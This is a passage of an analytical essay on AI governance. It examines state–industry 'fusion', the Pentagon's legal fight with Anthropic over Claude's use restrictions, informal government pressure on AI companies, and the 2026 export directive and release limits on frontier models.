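Fusion is easy to confuse with other unhealthy relationships between a state and an industry. They differ in whether the state can restrain the company and whether the company can refuse the state's demands.

| Arrangement | Can the state restrain the company? | Can the company refuse the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation at arm's length | Yes | Yes, within the law |
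| Regulatory capture | No | Yes |
| State command | Yes | No |
| Fusion | No | No |

The oil companies that captured the Minerals Management Service got lenient inspections and owed the agency nothing in return. In 1942, by contrast, the American government was clearly in command when it ordered carmakers to stop making civilian cars and build tanks and aircraft. Under fusion, neither side is clearly in charge, because although officials could still legally restrain the company and the company could still legally refuse them, each depends too much on the other to do so. Real relationships fall somewhere between these types, and a government can command one company while another captures it.

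### The steps of the objection

A law requiring officials to test every frontier model before release would create close ties between the officials and the companies. The testers would need months of access, secure computers and colleagues who understand the technology, many of whom come from the companies.

Through these ties, other parts of the government learn what the models can do and begin to use them. After a few years, intelligence analysts and military planners can't easily work without the models, so an order to withdraw a dangerous one would disrupt the government's own work.

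AI companies need government contracts, export licences, and permits for power plants and data centres. A company waiting for the government to approve its model will hesitate to turn down a request from that government.

Eventually the government and the companies stop checking each other, even without threats or bribes. When a safety official finds that a model is dangerous, the generals say they need it. A company that dislikes a surveillance programme keeps quiet because it is waiting for a licence.

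Only the first of these steps involves regulation. A government and AI companies can come to depend on each other without any safety oversight, so the objection counts against regulation only if oversight makes this dependence worse.

### Contracts, shares and appointments

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

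The government has also become a shareholder in the industry that supplies AI companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, paying $8.9 billion out of grants it had already awarded the company. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most questions. That month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government would then earn money from exports it is supposed to restrict when they endanger national security.

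A government stake in an AI company would create the same conflict. Suppose the government owned 10 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion. A stop order that cut the developer's value by a fifth would cost the Treasury $20 billion. With a 50 per cent stake, which Abdul El-Sayed has supported for the largest AI companies, the loss would be $100 billion. An official might still sign the order, but she would have to explain the loss to colleagues who had planned to spend the money.

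The democratic argument for public ownership is that people who now bear the risk without any reward would share the profits, and their representatives could vote as shareholders against a reckless release. A legislature could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the shares to an independent fund that has no contact with the regulator. But the more independent the fund is, the less say voters have in how it votes its shares.

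People also move between government and the AI industry. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, among them Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. David Sacks led AI policy at the White House that year while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm. Dean Ball, the critic of licensing and liability, helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before he went to OpenAI. A government without such people would understand AI less well. But these ties make it harder to keep the government and the companies independent of each other, even though they don't prove that anyone went easy on a former or future employer.

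### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it.

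Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, which are customers of the companies. If a company's model proved both dangerous and useful for spying, he would have to weigh public safety against the needs of agencies he is responsible for.

The accord does poorly on the four questions. The companies still make their own decisions, and the president can press them on whatever grounds he likes. A hospital that thinks a company has broken its promise has nowhere to complain, and the company would face no legal penalty. Each side also benefits from leaving the terms vague, since the companies avoid a statute and the president keeps his discretion.

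Fusion could grow in this setting, but the accord doesn't establish that it has happened. An external auditor might be a real check. Four days before the signing, one of the six companies had lost a case against the Pentagon, and it kept fighting the case afterwards.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of their quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic received Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military users were looser than its public terms and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon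 attacks without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it must accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Amodei argued in emails that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

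The negotiations stayed polite in private while both sides argued in public. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might declare Claude essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. It is hard to see how one product could be both a threat to national security and essential to it, so the two threats make more sense as a sign of how much the Pentagon wanted Claude.

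Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude for its payroll would have had to stop using Claude or stop selling to the Army.

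The Pentagon issued formal designations under two statutes on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, had justified them the day before in a four-page memo that described Anthropic as hostile and its models as open to manipulation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, mainly because other customers would leave. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company about the designation. So a developer can depend heavily on the state's favour even if it sells the state very little.

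### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on March 9, because different courts review designations under the two statutes. *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26, and that the government appealed a week later. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

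On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no proper hearing and misused the statute. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

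| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who sabotages or "otherwise manipulate[s]" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
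| Hearing | The company was entitled to one beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The majority decided that a company "manipulates" its model if it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives are good, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On this reading, Anthropic itself had caused the risk by building restrictions into Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that the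 company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

The courts, however, interpreted the same events differently on the question of retaliation. The majority, as quoted in Reason, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted only when he rejected its terms. When the government made a similar argument, Lin replied that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without troubling anyone. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

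The majority's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but less well why Hegseth wanted the boot supplier to stop using it, or why the government was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's newer Mythos model within weeks. Both rulings could still be partly right, because the majority was reviewing the narrower designation and Lin was reviewing the wider measures.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't decide the free speech question. In her view, Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries and didn't mean the Act to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

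On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

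On November 20, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court. In California, the government's appeal against the March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit. National Law Review reported after the September ruling that nothing further had happened in California, so Lin's permanent injunction remains in force alongside the Washington decision.

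### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth defended the designation with an argument much like the main one for regulation. If Anthropic's leaders should not decide alone which catastrophic risks the public will bear, the same reasoning suggests they should not decide how the country fights. Hegseth wrote that the "Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point about military authority in April.

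This is a serious argument, because voters elected the president and not Amodei, and Congress can forbid any weapon or form of surveillance it dislikes. If each supplier wrote its own limits on war into its contracts, the Pentagon's policy would depend on which company had the best model that year.

Commanders also need to know before a battle whether a system will work. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The majority accepted that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" because of the company's restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical technology may keep control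 over lawful military uses.

The evidence for this danger was thin, however. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or switch the model off, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions in the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. In one example of an unwanted refusal, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

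### Anthropic's case

Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use Claude to build autonomous weapons or watch Americans, but it didn't try to stop the Pentagon from doing either by other means. Lin wrote in March that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers.

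"All lawful uses" also provides less democratic control than it seems to. Officials make the first judgment about what is lawful, and much of their intelligence work is secret. When Congress has not yet considered a new technology, nearly any use of it is lawful, as Amodei argued about surveillance.

The main claim for regulation supports the Pentagon less than Hegseth's words suggest. Premise 1 is about companies that endanger the public, and it supports giving a public institution the power to stop them. It does not support punishing a company for refusing to help the government do something dangerous, just as a ban on selling contaminated drugs does not justify forcing a chemist to supply the state with poison.

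The company also does better on the four questions, though not completely. Anthropic's leaders held the decision to refuse, could base it on anything they liked and answered to no voters. But the Pentagon could escape the refusal by changing suppliers, and Anthropic would lose the contract if it was unreasonable. The designation was much harder for Anthropic to escape. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Secretary needs no evidence of bad intent, and the company can object only once the damage has begun.

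### Companies as a check on the state

A government that wants to watch millions of people, or to fire on a crowd, has always needed many people to help, and some of them refuse, leak information or work slowly. AI could do much of this work without such resistance, which would remove an unwritten check on government power. A developer that prohibits these uses restores a little of that check. In Pettit's terms, citizens are freer if their government can't easily acquire the means to dominate them, and it may not matter much to them whether a judge or a supplier prevents this.

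But companies that supply the state are a weak check on it, because the state needs only one willing developer. In the same way, it takes only one developer to release a dangerous model. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and the Pentagon carried on with other companies.

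A refusal is stronger when others join it. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their own names, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. None of these briefs committed a competitor to the same two limits.

The company also chooses whom to protect. Anthropic's restriction covered mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the restriction gave a resident of Lagos little protection. Another company might refuse to help the government for selfish reasons, or drop its limits when it needs a licence. Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause when competition made the pledge hard to keep.

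The best remedy would be for Congress to limit autonomous weapons and AI surveillance directly by law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude the worst ones, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth would make the final decision. Until Congress does this, a company's freedom to refuse protects the public somewhat, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing riskier. Contractors who read Henderson's dissent have a good reason to accept the next demand without arguing, which would bring them closer to fusion with the state than any safety rule has.

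### Whether safety rules would make fusion more likely

Most of these cases have little to do with safety regulation. The contracts and the two designations came from the government's role as a buyer. The Intel stake was industrial policy, and the payments on chips came from export controls. The accord and the Super Intelligence Force come closest to safety oversight, but they substitute for a statute rather than implement one.

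So the events of 2025 and 2026 give the first step of the objection little support, but they don't refute it either, because the United States has had no federal safety regulator for frontier AI that could have grown close to the companies. They do show that leaving the industry unregulated didn't keep it separate from the state.

Supporters of regulation go further and argue that written rules, enforced by a civilian agency and open to outsiders, would help to prevent fusion. Written rules make it harder for the agency to trade a lenient review for a military favour, because it has to justify each approval on other grounds. A civilian agency also doesn't lose a weapon or a source of intelligence when it blocks a model. Auditors, courts and public-interest groups can notice when the agency and the company have become too friendly, as the hospitals' association in the earlier example might.

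This check depends on keeping the overseer separate from the customer, and some current proposals don't. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency early access to frontier models, and the agency was reportedly already using one, Mythos, by April 2026. Its experts may be the best in the government at finding dangerous cyber capabilities, but the agency would also have a use for the capabilities they found. A civilian body could bring in those experts but make the decisions itself, and the agency could also report its findings to a congressional committee.

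Written rules can fail too. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under an act of Congress that lists the grounds for exclusion, and two judges read those grounds broadly. A safety statute also wouldn't normally control what the government buys, so a legislature that wanted to prevent fusion would have to limit the state as a customer as well as a regulator. It could, for example, require the state to publish the terms on which it buys AI and forbid it to punish a supplier for declining a sale.

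## Jawboning: informal government pressure on AI companies

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private party to do what officials cannot, or prefer not to, order by law. For example, an official can phone the chief executive of an AI company that is waiting for an export licence and ask him to delay releasing a model. This is a problem for the argument that regulation reduces concentrated power, because the appeals and time limits in a statute protect no one when officials get their way without using it.

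### Threats without orders

The term became popular after April 1962, when American steel companies raised their prices despite an earlier agreement not to. President John F. Kennedy had no legal power to set the price of steel, but he condemned the companies in public, and his administration threatened them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts. They backed down within days. A court had nothing to review, because nobody had ordered them to do anything. Within a year all the companies had raised their prices again, according to Genevieve Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026).

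Radio stations gave in more easily than steel companies. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, hinted that stations playing songs that glorified drugs might lose their licences. A few weeks later its staff gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country stopped playing them, and some dropped everything by certain artists. Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, attributes the difference to cost, since a station loses almost nothing by dropping a song, while a steel company that holds down its prices loses revenue on every ton.

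A company has a financial reason to comply with an informal government request if refusing would cost it more on average. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million by delaying a model for three weeks, but refusing would carry a 10 per cent chance that the government shuts the model down, at a cost of $1 billion. Refusing would then cost $100 million on average, so the developer delays. It hardly matters whether the shutdown would be legal, because the developer would already have lost much of the money by the time a judge overturned it. An official can therefore make an effective threat without necessarily having the legal power to carry it out.

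### What the First Amendment forbids

The First Amendment is the main constitutional limit on jawboning. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Although the commission had no power to ban books, the Supreme Court held that it had set up an informal system of censorship that violated the First Amendment.

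The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), after a school shooting in 2018 she offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped providing NRA-branded policies. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider whether ties to the group could harm their reputations. The Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether an official's conduct, which can include an offer of leniency, could reasonably be understood in context as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech.

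Before *Vullo*, lower courts disagreed about when government pressure became unconstitutional. Some asked only whether the official was trying to suppress speech through threats, while others also required a threat so strong that its target had no reasonable choice but to comply. Lakier argues that *Vullo* bans any intentional use of threats or promises to evade the constitutional limits on an official's power, even if the threat is mild or the target ignores it. She acknowledges that the Court did not expressly reject the decisions requiring a stronger threat, so some judges may keep following them. Her reading is easier to apply, because phone calls leave few records and judges would often lack evidence of how frightened a company was.

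Getting such a claim heard in court is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the month after *Vullo*, two states and several social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own rules, had caused particular removals or was likely to cause more. The platforms wouldn't have to prove this, but companies rarely sue officials who can investigate them or hold up their mergers, and the people harmed by the pressure may never learn of it. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo herself was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

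### Chatbot answers and model releases

Missouri had been a leading plaintiff in *Murthy*, but its attorney general soon pressured AI companies. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal documents. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

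Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. If they do, an official who threatens a company over its chatbot's opinion of a president is doing something close to what *Vullo* forbids. Lakier thinks the rule should also cover officials who coerce companies into promoting speech, such as praise for the president. But a company could change such an answer as easily as a radio station drops a song, and users might not notice.

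The rule in *Vullo* protects decisions about releasing a model much less well. It stops officials from doing indirectly what the Constitution bars them from doing directly. Congress could probably authorise an agency to delay a model that helps people hack, so an official who asks for a delay is not clearly evading the Constitution. He may be evading Congress, which hasn't given him that power, much as Kennedy did with steel, but *Vullo* does not cover this. Ordinary administrative law also offers little protection, because courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, which don't include requests made over the phone.

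A developer could argue that releasing a model is a form of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export controls on encryption source code as a restriction on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion and the government relaxed its rules. The argument is weaker for most frontier models because nobody reads a model's weights the way programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and the customers of an online service never receive the weights.

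The First Amendment applies if officials attack a release to punish the company for its opinions. That motive is hard to prove, as the two conflicting rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show.

### The testing order of May and June 2026

By the spring of 2026, federal officials were testing some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements between the companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House planned an executive order to make this testing more regular. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes a leaked draft under which the National Security Agency would have led classified testing to determine which models qualified. Developers could then have given the government and "trusted partners" a 90-day window of early access to find and fix weaknesses in software before the public got the model. The draft stated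 that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a signing ceremony for the order on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, who had recently been the president's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly told Trump that some people in the industry worried voluntary review would become a licensing regime. Informal pressure can evidently work on officials too, and a former official with direct access to the president had more influence over the order than any member of the public.

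Trump signed a new version on June 2, with a window of up to 30 days. Ten days later, officials decided to stop a model, when the government had not yet set up the process described in the new version.

### The export directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Only selected users could access Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

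At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that Americans could in theory have kept their access. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

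Accounts differ on how much the letter explained. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick mentioned a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy and found that it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports could be accurate if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

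Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attribute the government's alarm to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, though they say the cause is still unclear.

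The legal basis was disputed from the start:

- The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in particular a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted.
- Other experts pointed out that users reach a model like Fable remotely, while it stays on computers in the developer's control. Export regulations do not cover remote access.
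- Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without setting a rule for others. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Act does allow interim controls by letter, but it also calls for several departments to take part in identifying emerging technologies.

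The Act also exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost daily.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported, and DW adds that the company had agreed to proactively look for security risks and address them. That promise goes well beyond which foreigners may use a model, and Anthropic made it while its best products were offline.

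The directive was a formal order, so it wasn't strictly jawboning, but it may have begun that way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model the government knew somebody had jailbroken, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's statement partly supports this. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* quotes the company's objection that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason for "recalling a commercial model", which suggests it had heard the request and disagreed.

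Some critics of the directive did not object to government recalls as such. Brad Carson of Public First, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, said the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The National quotes Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University asking why any company would rely on American models if the US government could force their withdrawal at any moment. Sacks denied that the directive was related to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

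The best defence of the directive is that officials had found a possible danger before any procedure existed for dealing with it. If the bypass had been as serious as they feared, waiting would have been worse than an imperfect order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs options between those two extremes. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to fix the bypass within a few days, without cutting off the resident of Lagos because of her nationality.

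### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that two White House offices, for cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI to give the model first to a small group of partners the government had approved. Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026).

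OpenAI agreed, and announced the limited release on June 26. It said this kind of process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

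None of these reports mentions a threat. OpenAI may have agreed partly on the merits, since both it and the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI also called the limited release the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. But officials didn't need to threaten OpenAI, because the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline with one letter. In the earlier calculation, Anthropic's experience made a shutdown look more likely, which raised the expected loss from refusing.

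A court would find little to review in this request, because no public document ordered OpenAI to do anything. Gold reports that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge, because the request came from the White House and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. A hospital that wanted to use GPT-5.6 to find flaws in its software would have needed approval from officials who had published no criteria. Those officials could also have let a security firm they liked use the model weeks before its competitors. The arrangement does badly on all four questions, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

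### Export controls as a general threat

By October Michael was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for the government's relations with AI companies, and he turned the June episode into a warning to them. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed, in an interview with The Information, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He compared them to past limits on exporting encryption and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents his remarks as a vow to use such tools against companies that don't cooperate with the government.

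A month earlier, Michael had opposed regulating AI before release and wanted the government to enforce existing laws when products failed, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives, so he accepts something like premise 1. Enforcing existing law is a respectable alternative to new rules when the law specifies what a company must do. For example, a company can read a consumer protection statute that forbids deception and comply with it. But no statute requires a company to cooperate with the government in general. If officials impose export controls on companies that fail to cooperate, the companies have to guess what would satisfy them.

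### Regulation by the president

Informal threats are easier to make when the formal power behind them is broad and courts seldom review it. *Presidential Regulation*, by the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, describes how presidents have come to regulate parts of the economy directly, bypassing both Congress and their own agencies. President Biden created rules for AI developers this way, and President Trump, in his first term, regulated the equipment that telecommunications companies could buy.

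Meyer and Sitaraman identify three features of presidential action. The president acts under powers that Congress has given to him personally, often in very broad terms, or under his own constitutional authority. Courts review his decisions less strictly than an agency's, especially in foreign affairs and national security. He can also act faster, because he can cut short the usual consultation between departments and is not subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to invite comments on most draft rules.

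They expect this kind of regulation to grow, partly because Congress is deadlocked and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. The second cause is a problem for people who want courts to control regulators, because an administration has reason to move its decisions to the White House if judges check agencies more strictly than they check presidents.

Trump's June 2 order came from the president, but it was a voluntary framework and regulated very little. The letter to Anthropic came from a department, so it doesn't strictly fit the definition. But the exemption in the export statute had much the same effect, because it let Commerce act within hours and without public comment.

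### Whether a new law adds a lever or replaces one

Critics of regulation can argue that the government can use any power it has over a company to pressure it informally, and the cases above provide plenty of evidence for this.

| Case | What officials wanted | Power behind the pressure | Why the power exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1962 | Lower prices | Antitrust law and defence contracts | To protect competition and supply the armed forces |
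| Radio, 1971 | Fewer songs about drugs | Broadcast licences | To share out the airwaves |
| Insurers, 2018 | A break with the NRA | Insurance supervision | To protect policyholders |
| Chatbots, 2025 | Answers more favourable to Trump | Consumer protection law | To prevent deception |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Withdrawal of a model | Export controls | To keep technology from adversaries |

Legislatures created most of these powers for good reasons, but officials used them, or allegedly used them, for other purposes. Officials could do the same with a frontier AI law. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services, which Vullo used to run, will administer the RAISE Act, and the attorney general can sue for penalties. A future superintendent could offer not to refer a developer to the attorney general over a late incident report if its chatbot stopped criticising the governor. *Vullo*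 would forbid this, but the prohibition would help only if the public found out about the offer.

Supporters of regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the same table, since none of these powers comes from a law on AI safety. The United States had no licensing system for AI models in June 2026, yet the government took a model off the market in one evening. Frazier and Rozenshtein make this argument about the order cancelled in May, writing that opponents of even a voluntary process left the government to act through back channels, on terms set case by case, rather than keeping it out of AI.

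The supporters seem to have the stronger argument on narrow laws. AI companies already need export licences, permits and government contracts. If the threat of withholding these is enough to make a company comply, the small fines in a disclosure law add little pressure. But a broad licensing power that let an official block any model "in the public interest" would be a stronger lever than any in the table.

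But even a narrow law reduces jawboning only if it closes the other routes officials can use to stop a model. If a statute set out a fair procedure but left the export power as it is, an official in a hurry would probably still send a letter under the export power. The FRONTIER Act would close the other routes only to officials who act on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A written procedure also has to be made to work. The procedure in the June 2 order existed on paper when Lutnick sent his letter, but nobody had made it work.

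### Pressure that serves the public

Banning all informal government pressure would shield AI companies from democratic accountability as well as from coercion. Lakier points out that officials who criticise powerful companies can make them more responsive to public concerns, and that companies otherwise answer to hardly anyone for how they run important forums for public debate. She cites the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who thinks it would be undemocratic if politicians could no longer argue for the policies they had promised once they were elected.

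The same applies to catastrophic risk. A senator who calls a release reckless gives a voice to people who have no vote on it, and a voice is part of what they lack under premise 2. Officials also know things that companies don't. If an intelligence agency learns that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, an official should phone the developer that night, and the developer may well want to act on the warning.

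Lakier argues that criticism and advice become unlawful only when an official attaches a penalty or a reward to them. On this view, President Biden could accuse social media platforms of killing people with medical misinformation, as long as he didn't threaten them with regulation for it. Officials can make the distinction clearer by explaining their reasons and stating that the company is free to refuse. That assurance is harder to believe when the official's department also issues the company's export licences.

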